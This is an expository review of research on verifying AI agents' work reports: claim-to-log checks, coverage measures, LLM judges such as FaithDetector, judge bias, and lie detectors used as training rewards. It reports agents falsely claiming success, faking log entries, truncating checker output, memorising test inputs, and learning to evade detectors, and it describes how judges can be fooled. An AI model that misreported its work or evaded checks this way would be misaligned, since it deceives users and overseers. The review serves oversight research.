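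*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, expresses the requirement as a formula. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

Q ⊆ ⋃ supports(e), for all e in R ∩ O

In the formula, Q is the set of relevant assertions in the report, and R is the set of records the report cites. O is the set of observations that the agent actually received and that pass checks on their version and content. supports(e) is the set of assertions that record e supports. The formula requires every assertion in Q to be supported by at least one cited record that the agent received and that is still valid. Citing a file the agent never opened or a test of an old version does not count. In the benchmark's code tasks, there must be a passing test run for the workspace the agent hands in.

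### A worked example

The following example is invented. A user asks an agent to review a project of 40 files, fix a login bug and add the change to an open pull request. The agent reports:

> I reviewed all 40 files and fixed the bug. All 212 tests pass. The change is in the pull request, and I did not touch any configuration.

According to the log, the agent received text from 31 files. It edited the login code once, then ran 18 tests. All of them passed, but none reproduces the bug. The agent pushed the change to a different branch from the one the pull request uses. The harness recorded every file change, including those made by commands the agent ran, and none affected a configuration file.

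| Claim | Type | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed all 40 files | Scope | Text from 31 files | Contradicted |
| Fixed the bug | Outcome | One edit, but no test that reproduces the bug | Unsupported |
| All 212 tests pass | Outcome | 18 passing tests | Unsupported |
| The change is on the pull request | Outcome | One push, to another branch | Contradicted |
| Touched no configuration | Non-action | A complete record of file changes, with none to configuration | Supported |

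The claim about the tests is unsupported rather than contradicted, because the 194 tests the agent didn't run might pass. If the agent had written that it *ran* all 212, the log would contradict that claim. The log would support the claim about the bug if one of the 18 tests had failed because of the bug before the edit and passed after it.

The last verdict depends on what the harness records. A test run can change files that its command doesn't name. If the harness had saved only the commands and their printed output, the claim about the configuration could not be confirmed or refuted, even though nothing in the log would look suspicious.

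A faithful report would read:

> I read at least part of 31 of the 40 files and did not open the other nine, which I list below. I made one edit to the login code that should fix the bug, but I have not reproduced the bug to confirm this. After the edit, I ran 18 of the 212 tests, and they passed. I pushed the change to a separate branch, so it is not on the pull request yet. I did not change any configuration files.

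This version is longer than the original, but the user now knows what remains to be done. An agent could also avoid false claims by writing only that it had made some changes and could not vouch for them. Yang and colleagues warn against rewarding this kind of report because it leaves out real progress. In their example, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting code. A good correction would still list the places the agent did update and identify the button as unfinished.

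### How to measure coverage

A reviewer who says that an agent saw 31 of 40 files needs a rule for when a file counts as seen. Smyth and colleagues counted a file if a tool output contained a line found only in that file.

To find those lines, their program collects every non-empty line from every file, converts it to lower case, removes punctuation and symbols, and evens out the spacing. It keeps only the lines that occur in a single file, because finding one of them in an output shows which file the agent saw. A line such as "return none" may occur in dozens of files, so it can't be used to identify the file.

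The program then calculates two measures:

Files touched = files with at least one unique line in a tool output ÷ all files that have a unique line

Lines read = unique lines in tool outputs ÷ all unique lines

Suppose a file has 100 lines, of which 40 also occur elsewhere, such as in a standard licence notice, and 60 are unique. If a search prints three of the unique lines, the file counts as touched, but the agent has read only 5% of its unique lines. Two identical copies of a file have no unique lines, so the calculation excludes them.

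The two measures can give different verdicts on the same claim. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs. It had touched every one but read only 57% of the lines, so the claim passes under the lenient rule but fails if "read" means read in full. It still found all three planted defects. Smyth and colleagues counted an agent as having seen a particular defect only if it had read every line needed to identify it.

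Agents can make the scope of their work easier to check by saying how they covered each part. In a review of the payments service, Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and searched about 120 others for specific problems. According to the log, it never opened 54 files, all from the groups it said it had only searched, so a reader of the report would have known where the review was less thorough.

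*SearchAtlas* (2026) measures a web-searching agent's coverage against the question, since the agent has no fixed set of files to cover. If a question sets several independent conditions, the measure is the share of them that the agent used in the queries supporting its answer. This can reveal a condition the agent ignored, but it doesn't show whether the agent established that its answer meets the conditions it searched for.

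### Linking claims to evidence

Finding the evidence for a claim takes time because a log lists events in order without marking which ones are relevant. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns the log into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a claim and follow links to the evidence. The system runs alongside an ordinary session of a coding agent, in this case Codex.

The graph has three layers. The bottom layer contains trace records, which preserve individual messages, tool calls and results. The middle layer groups these records into evidence nodes. Each evidence node is either a single piece of work, such as a command with its output, or an object, such as a file or plot. The top layer groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the task, such as inspecting data, running an analysis or making a claim.

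Six types of link connect the nodes:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| Uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something |
| Informs | A result shapes a later plan or action |
| Checked by | A later test or inspection checks a change or result |
| Supports | A piece of evidence justifies a claim or decision |

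Only the bottom layer is built by fixed rules. A program copies the session's transcript unchanged and sorts its rows into trace records, marking any that it doesn't recognise. A language model then reads the records and decides how to group and link them. Its choices include the "supports" links, which matter most to someone checking a claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They treat the graph as an index and keep the original records one click away.

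They tried the system on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned a set of air-quality measurements and described the daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph connected this failure to the repair, the successful second run and the finished plot. A reviewer could trace the reported pattern back through the plot and tables to the source data.

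In the other session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function passed its tests before the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes. The agent then added a safeguard and another test. In its final report, it mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed the test of the main behaviour separately from the test of the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what each had established.

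These case studies show that the system can link a claim to its evidence in a readable way. They do not measure whether it helps reviewers catch more false claims or work faster, and neither describes the graph exposing a false report. These effects are worth measuring because a clearer display can also give false confidence. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a display that linked requirements to the agent's steps made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

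### Attaching the evidence during the work

A system can link each claim to its supporting evidence while the agent works, instead of reconstructing the links afterwards. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming to have finished a task should state which version the claim covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. They suggest the same for notes an agent leaves for a later session, where it should separate confirmed results from checks still to do. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form help users make better decisions.

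A related method for search agents has better evidence behind it. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answer must meet several conditions. For each possible answer and each condition, their Epistemic Ledger records whether the search results satisfy the condition, refute it or leave it unknown. It separately records whether the agent affirms the condition, denies it or doesn't address it. An answer is "underverified" if the search results don't satisfy every condition, so a correct answer can be underverified if the agent partly guessed it.

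In one example, an agent settles on the singer Drake as its answer. The search results confirm that he meets one condition, but the agent asserts without evidence that he meets another and overlooks a result showing that he fails a third. Separating the evidence from the agent's beliefs makes it possible to tell the unsupported claim from the overlooked result. Agents also sometimes give up after repeating searches that add nothing, or stop before they have addressed every condition.

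Ko and colleagues then showed agents an up-to-date record of the conditions as they worked. The largest improvements they found were a 26.5% reduction in underverified answers and an 11.6% gain in accuracy. The accuracy result is more convincing, because a language model keeps the record and may misjudge the evidence. The record of the agent's beliefs is even less reliable, because the model infers those beliefs from the agent's reasoning text, which can leave out what led to an answer.

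A harness can also keep a task open until there is evidence that the work is finished. *StructAgent* (2026), a system for agents that use a computer over many steps, checks an agent's claim to be done before accepting it. One task was to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. The agent said it was done when only 8 were in place, and the checking program rejected the claim and kept the task open until all the cities were there. Another agent, working without this check, left many cells blank and pasted a search query into one. This is a single example, but the method suits tasks where the user can list in advance what a finished result must contain.

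### What a log cannot settle

A log shows that text reached the model, but not that the model used it. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 received the file in which a fraud alarm was disabled and still didn't report the problem. The coverage measure also still counts text that the harness later removed from the prompt to save space. A reviewer can therefore use the log to refute "I reviewed every file", but can confirm only the weaker claim that every file's text reached the model.

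Filters can keep lines that would disprove a claim out of the log, as with the code checker whose output an agent cut down before reporting "All clean". Filters can also hide a failure code. When one program passes its output to another, a typical command shell reports by default only whether the last program succeeded, so the log may record a success because the filter worked, even though the check failed. Reviewers should read the whole command before they rely on its result.

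Some actions leave no record of their own. For example, a log may contain one entry for a setup script that changed hundreds of files. Kim and colleagues capture events through hooks, which notify another program of what Codex is doing, but warn that hooks may miss some kinds of tool use. They consider the full transcript more complete. A missing entry matters little when other entries support an agent's claim that it did something, but if the agent falsely says it did not do something, a missing entry can make that claim look true.

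Even a log that the agent cannot edit contains text that the agent can influence. If an agent runs a command that only prints "212 passed", the harness will record that output. The output is evidence of a test run only if the command started the tests. Agents have also tried to fake entries in logs they expected someone to inspect.

An agent's logs of its own work need to be checked against an outside record. In one *AgentSWE* task, the builders had to extend OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, so that it could recover from crashes. The benchmark kept a separate record of what happened to the files. In one test, an extended agent reported that it had applied a set of changes exactly once. The separate record showed that it had never applied them to the local copy, where a file was still missing.

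## Can another AI model do the checking?

Reading logs is slow, so an obvious shortcut is to give the report and the log to a second model and ask it to find the false claims. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this works. In June, Advani found that LLM judges could barely tell false success from real success. In November, Yang and colleagues described a model-based checker that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in real work reports and raised few false alarms. The models had different tasks and different evidence, which explains much of the gap between the results.

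### Judges against word counts

Advani used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. A program compares the final database with the state the task requires, so the agent's words don't affect the verdict. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by their closing messages. A run counted as a false success if the message had phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure, and as an honest failure if it had phrases such as "I cannot" and no claim of completion. Runs whose messages had both or neither counted as ambiguous.

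| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, of failures | Honest failure, of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% |

Most runs succeeded, so false successes were only about 6% of all runs. They were rare in telecom, where the customer could check the result independently. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Although the Qwen model is a reasoning model, it tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

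A second collection came from AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out tasks in apps such as email, payments and music. When an agent stops, it records "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success", since their records carried no information. The models were old, such as GPT-4o.

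Advani then tested how well judges could pick out the false successes, using a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On tau2-bench, the best result from any of the five judge models was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden. Advani also tried showing the judges the whole run, removing everything the agent had said, giving them a checklist and making them go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges were also given the official task specification, including the expected actions.

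Much simpler programs did better. They counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to those that appeared in fewer runs, and fed the results to a standard classifier. On tasks that were not in their training data, these classifiers scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench and up to 0.95 on AppWorld. Each check took about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Advani argues that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than failed runs with admissions. The judges correctly relied on the admissions but also relied on the false claims. But this can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's performance only from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52.

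AppWorld agents write no closing message, and the judges saw only the list of calls to the apps. Advani concludes that the judges took a long, complex list as a sign of a finished task, even if the calls only read data and changed nothing. The best judge scored 0.54.

That score is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because every AppWorld run in the comparison had failed and the two groups differed only in whether the agent admitted it. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would score 0.5. For the same reason, the classifier's 0.95 shows that it could predict which failing agents would claim success, but not whether it could tell failed work from finished work.

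### Are the labels circular?

The classifiers might have scored well on tau2-bench just by rediscovering the phrases that Advani used to label false successes. Those phrases came from the closing messages, and Advani trained the classifiers partly on closing messages.

Advani gives three replies. Removing the classifier's 30 most important words and phrases lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. This is weak evidence, since more than 1,800 other features remained, and many could be near-synonyms. With the closing message hidden, the AUROC was still 0.924, which is much better evidence that the signal runs through the whole conversation. On AppWorld, the labels came from a database field and the classifier saw only app calls, so no wording could leak from one to the other. But all of those runs had failed, which is the limitation just described.

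A different shortcut may also have helped the classifier. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs but only about 2% of the false successes, so a classifier that could only recognise telecom conversations would score about 0.71 on the full collection. The judges couldn't gain as much from this because they were tested on a smaller set in which Advani balanced the domains. The classifier reportedly scored 0.83 on that set too, so the shortcut doesn't explain its lead. Still, a classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, so a company that wanted to use one would need labelled examples from its own work.

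Advani also reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These two figures are not comparable. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published numbers:

share = precision × share reviewed ÷ share found

Precision is the fraction of flagged items that are false. It is 0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of the runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most about 22% of the cases, so the judge found more than half of what was possible. The classifier still did better, but by less than the comparison suggests.

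### A judge that the researchers discarded

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had planned to estimate how many claims in real coding reports were unsupported. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model judged the rest after seeing a list of candidate actions. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims given to it by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
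|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims and the researchers accepted 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99, a rate of 0.556. Given how often each said "supported", chance alone would produce agreement of 0.455. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore

(0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

That is very low. Worse, the errors mostly favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejected only 7 that they accepted. It estimated that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and the researchers concluded from this only that the true figure was probably higher.

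The test was hard because the rules had already dealt with the easy claims, leaving those for which a reviewer would most want help. Publishing the failed check was useful, because a study that skipped the check would have reported the 35.3% as a finding.

### FaithDetector

FaithDetector, the checker built by Yang and colleagues, uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete work report, along with the conversation and tool records from before it. The researchers withheld everything that came afterwards, including any complaint from the user or admission by the agent, because these would have revealed the answer.

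FaithDetector splits the report into checkable claims and compares each one with the records. Using the researchers' taxonomy of false claims, the model checks whether reported counts and test results match the output, whether the evidence concerns the right object and version, whether the work covers everything the agent says it covers, and whether anything supports the agent's technical explanations. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

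For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports that people had already annotated.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Precision of the flags | 90.93% | 78.75% |
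| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over the faithful and unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, while the plain request turned up nothing clearly wrong.

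FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged one agent's claim to have generated a lock file with npm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. A reviewer would probably find such a false alarm annoying but quick to dismiss.

The score covers only claims that the annotators listed and could settle from the records. A false claim that everyone overlooked would not count as a miss. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

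### Why the results differ

An AUROC of 0.64 and a macro-F1 of 93% are on different scales. A checker that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can be put roughly on the AUROC scale with the formula

(1 + share of false items flagged − share of true items flagged) ÷ 2

This gives about 0.92 for FaithDetector and 0.78 for the plain request. The discarded judge gets 0.61, close to Advani's best judge. The gap between the studies is therefore real, and it could have several causes.

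Newer models are part of the explanation. Advani's judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra beat them even with the plain request. But a newer model may only be stricter. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether an agent completed a web task in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge, the share of failures it passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Agreement with human labels (kappa) improved only from 0.31 to 0.43.

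A redesigned judge, also running on GPT-5.2, reached 0.64. It writes its criteria before seeing what the agent did, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The researchers had tuned it on the same 140 runs, which inflates that score, but it also beat the older design on a set labelled by outside annotators, with a kappa of 0.58 against 0.36 when both ran on GPT-5.2.

Access to the log also matters a lot. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) returned to tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks with newer judges, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was asked whether the agent had resolved the problem, scored 0.73 at separating successes from failures. A judge that saw only the conversation, and was asked how satisfying it felt, scored 0.49. Human satisfaction ratings were no better. Of the conversations that a human panel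 found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, about the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. The 0.73 isn't directly comparable with Advani's results because the failures in *GAUGE* include honest ones, which are easier to recognise.

Those two judges differed in what they saw and in what the researchers asked them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separated these factors using an artificial customer-service desk. A script produced flawless runs, and a program then inserted a single fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Most types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

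A small open-weight model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching flawless runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. When the same model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on the matching flawless ones. It did better still when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 flawless runs.

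The same experiment suggests that telling a model to check an agent's steps doesn't make it check the agent's claims about them. In 50 runs, the program added one of four invented sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The log contained no subscription, but the judge went through all the steps, found that each followed the procedure and approved the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 attempts, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

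This makes a convincing case that asking about individual claims is part of why FaithDetector succeeded. Checking whether the log supports "I ran the tests" is a much narrower job than deciding whether an agent completed a task, which depends on every requirement, including company rules that the judge may lack or misapply. But the plain request also covered unfaithful claims and did much worse, so the detailed guidance probably helped too. Yang and colleagues didn't test the taxonomy separately from the rest of the procedure.

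The table puts these comparisons on the same rough scale. In each row, both designs used the same model, as far as the papers specify.

| Study | Weaker design | Score | Stronger design | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Conversation only, rates satisfaction | 0.49 | Tool calls and goal, rates resolution | 0.73 |
| Mohammadi | Reply only | 0.64 | Every step, told to check each | 0.93 |
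| Rosset and colleagues | Existing judge | 0.73 | Criteria matched to screenshots | 0.84 |
| Yang and colleagues | Plain request | 0.78 | Claims checked with a taxonomy | 0.92 |

The source of the labels could account for some of the remaining gap. In Advani's study, a program labeled runs by comparing databases, and a run could fail because of a detail that is hard to spot in the conversation. The text format described for the classifiers also cuts each tool result to 300 characters. If the judges received the same text, some of the evidence was missing. Yang and colleagues' annotators worked from the same records as FaithDetector and set aside claims that the records couldn't settle, so a perfect score was possible in principle.

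Human labels don't guarantee high scores, as the discarded judge shows, and they can be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always because the reasoning identified a failure they had missed. A fairer comparison, which nobody seems to have run yet, would test FaithDetector on Advani's false successes, where the correct answer comes from a database.

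### When false claims are rare

Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms if false claims are rare. FaithDetector's precision of 91% depends on the share of unfaithful claims in its test set, which readers can calculate from the published figures.

Let p be the share of claims that are unfaithful, r the share of these that the checker catches, and f the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flags. Then

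precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Rearranging this gives the ratio of unfaithful to faithful claims:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (precision ÷ (1 − precision)) × (f ÷ r)

With FaithDetector's figures, the right side is (0.9093 ÷ 0.0907) × (0.0224 ÷ 0.8698), or about 0.258. So p, the share of claims that were unfaithful, is 0.258 ÷ 1.258, or about 20.5%.

Now suppose the checker makes errors at the same rates on work where only 2% of claims are unfaithful. For 10,000 claims, the results would be as follows.

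| | 20.5% unfaithful | 2% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 2,050 | 200 |
| Caught (86.98%) | 1,783 | 174 |
| Faithful claims | 7,950 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (2.24%) | 178 | 220 |
| Precision | 1,783 ÷ 1,961 = 91% | 174 ÷ 394 = 44% |

More than half of the flags would be wrong, even though the checker itself would be no worse. With the plain request, only about 23% of the flags would be right.

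A precision of 44% is fine if someone reviews the flags, since they would check 394 claims instead of 10,000 and find 174 of the 200 false ones. But the flags would be a poor basis for rejecting reports automatically. The test set had almost six claims per report, so at these rates about one in eight completely faithful reports would get at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

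A small test can easily miss false alarms. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised none in 100 flawless runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs had faults, the share of its alarms that were correct could be between 55% and 100%. The judge also did worse on mistakes that agents made on their own. It flagged 44 of 50 runs that a program had cut short, but only 6 of 13 in which a real agent had stopped early.

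### Judges from the same family

If a company uses only one developer's models, the model that checks a report may be from the same family as the one that wrote it, or may even be the same model. Several studies have found that judges favour work from such models. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how agents handled complaints, and each favoured agents from its own family most. The effect was smallest for GPT-5.

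Bodhwani and colleagues measured the size of this bias by comparing two judges. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, so they measured how much larger the gap was for Claude agents than for others. It was 0.75 points larger on a seven-point scale. This hardly changed the overall ranking of the agents, but it could easily affect whether an agent passes a fixed threshold.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the detailed scoring criteria did not weaken the bias, and the paper concludes that changing such criteria is not an effective way to control it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew with output length on a health benchmark and a coding benchmark. This may also affect work reports, which can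 be long.

Favouritism may be less of a problem than shared mistakes. If an agent and its judge misread a test result in the same way, the judge will approve the agent's claim even if it has no preference for the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on multiple-choice questions, where judges marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it too. As a result, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer.

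Choosing a judge from another developer should help, but its errors still won't be independent of the agent's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Adding more judges may not help much. When two agents were nearly equal, Bodhwani and colleagues' best judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, and so did the average of four judges from two developers. Mohammadi found that a majority vote over three answers from the same model tripled the cost with no measurable gain.

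FaithDetector probably benefited from checking mostly the work of other models. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the sessions it was tested on came from Claude Code. It might do worse on reports written by GPT-6 Astra itself.

### Using the checker as a training reward

A developer could go further and penalise agents in training whenever a checker flags their reports. This would raise the chance of catching a false claim, which should encourage agents to report honestly. But training also rewards any false claim that the checker misses, and the agent gets many attempts to find one.

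Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on small Llama models. Their detector looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. In the scheme behind the training, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie is worth on average

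2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than 1 whenever d is above a third, so by this calculation a detector that catches half of all lies should be enough. But with reinforcement learning, the models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. The calculation fails because it assumes that the model lies at random. In training, the model learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so the detector's average catch rate stopped mattering.

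Models trained with a better lie detector were much more honest. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped, as did training it on a fixed set of answers, which gave it less chance to experiment.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, slightly higher than FaithDetector's 87%. That threshold may not apply to work reports, because their experiment used one dataset, small models and a very different kind of detector. Still, the gap suggests that a checker can be good enough to help a reviewer but not good enough to train on.

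Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave it but didn't make the predictions more accurate.

Some checkers would be easier to fool than others. Advani's word-count classifiers rely on features such as "been successfully", so an agent could evade them by rephrasing its reports. When Advani had a model rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, the classifier changed its verdict to false success in only 10 of 50 cases. A checker that compares each claim with the log should be harder to fool with a change of tone alone, but an agent could still learn to make claims too vague to check.

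Cundy and Gleave also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training to test whether the model has become more honest or has only adapted to the detector. For work reports, a second language model would be a weak choice for that monitor if it shares the first one's blind spots.

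## What can be checked without relying on the report or the log?

A report can match the log and still describe wrong work. If an agent writes tests that miss a bug, runs them and reports that they all passed, the report is true but the bug is still there. To find such errors, someone needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the state of the database after the run, a test that someone else wrote or the text of a cited page.

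### Looking at the result

The most direct check is to look at the thing the agent says it changed. For example, a user who reads that a refund went through can open the payment record. This shows whether the change exists and rarely takes more than a minute. It doesn't show what steps the agent took, and finding out what else the agent changed requires comparing the whole state of the system before and after.

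Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reach the right state in the wrong way. They used tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in Advani's study. GPT-5 judged whether the agent in each run had followed company policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A run was a "corrupt success" if the benchmark scored it as a success but it failed any of these checks.

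| Agent | Domain | Successes, of all runs | Successes without a violation, of all runs | Successes with a violation, of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

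The researchers manually confirmed about 94% of the 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged. That is good evidence that the violations were real, but not that the judge found them all.

The count treats serious and minor violations alike. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds, which no airline would accept. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of the 58 runs with perfect scores on the newer benchmark, but the most common violation across its Claude runs was a minor one, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

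The state check can also be wrong. In some of the runs Cao and colleagues read, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent never got to act, but the run still passed.

### Does a second pair of eyes keep agents honest?

In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, only 3% of failures were false successes, possibly because the customer could check the result. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work will object when the agent says it is fixed, so the agent has to keep working or admit failure. The overall failure rates fit this explanation, since 11% of telecom runs failed, compared with 22% in both the airline and the retail tasks.

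But the telecom tasks also differ in content, and the lower failure rate could be explained just as well by their being easier. The 3% comes from 15 cases in a single domain, and Advani treats it as an observation, not as proof of a cause. The type of task can also affect the rate within AppWorld, where the share of false successes ranged from 65% for shopping on Amazon to 95% for Spotify. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order.

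That is still less than the gap of more than 40 points between telecom and the other two domains, so the customer's access probably explains some of that gap. Running the same telecom tasks with a customer who can't check would show how much. Asking the person affected whether the problem has gone away takes almost no effort.

### Running the work again from a clean copy

An agent's code may work only because of something on the agent's machine, such as a package it installed earlier. To check for this, a reviewer can copy the delivered files to a fresh machine, follow the agent's instructions and see whether the code still works.

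Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested whether 300 projects written by three coding agents would run as delivered. The prompts asked for code that would run in a clean environment, with every required package listed. Only 205 projects (68%) ran. The rate was 89% for Python, 62% for JavaScript and 44% for Java. Most failures came from errors in the code, such as bad syntax or wrong file paths, rather than from missing packages. Each failed project took about 15 minutes to debug. The agents date from 2025, so current ones may well do better, but running the code takes little human time and is still worth doing.

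A program that starts can still do the wrong thing. If the agent reports a measurement, the reviewer also has to compare the new result with the reported one. This requires the same data and often the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of AI systems for doing research release their code, but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. Repeating a large experiment can also be expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, includes a file that lists the command for reproducing each main claim, so a reader can rerun one result instead of all of them.

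If another agent does the rerun, its work has to be checked too. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Some ran the wrong experiment, and others ran nothing and repeated a number from the released files.

Searching the agent's output files for a reported number is a poor substitute for a rerun, because the number may be there but come from a different experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were of this kind, and a search for the number alone would have accepted 87% to 95% of them.

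The researchers therefore built a program that also tests whether the text around a number refers to the right result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the correct source. But it certified only 23% of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of error. A certificate also doesn't show whether the experiment was any good.

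### Tests the agent did not write or see

If an agent misunderstands a task, its own tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Tests written by someone else avoid this, but an agent that can see them can write code that does little beyond passing them.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests that check each feature separately. For a database, these might test joining tables and grouping results. Hidden tests then combine the features, for instance in one query that joins and groups. The specification already requires the combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. The researchers calculate

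Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its results on visible and hidden tests. One agent could truthfully have reported that all visible tests passed, even though its 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs in a table.

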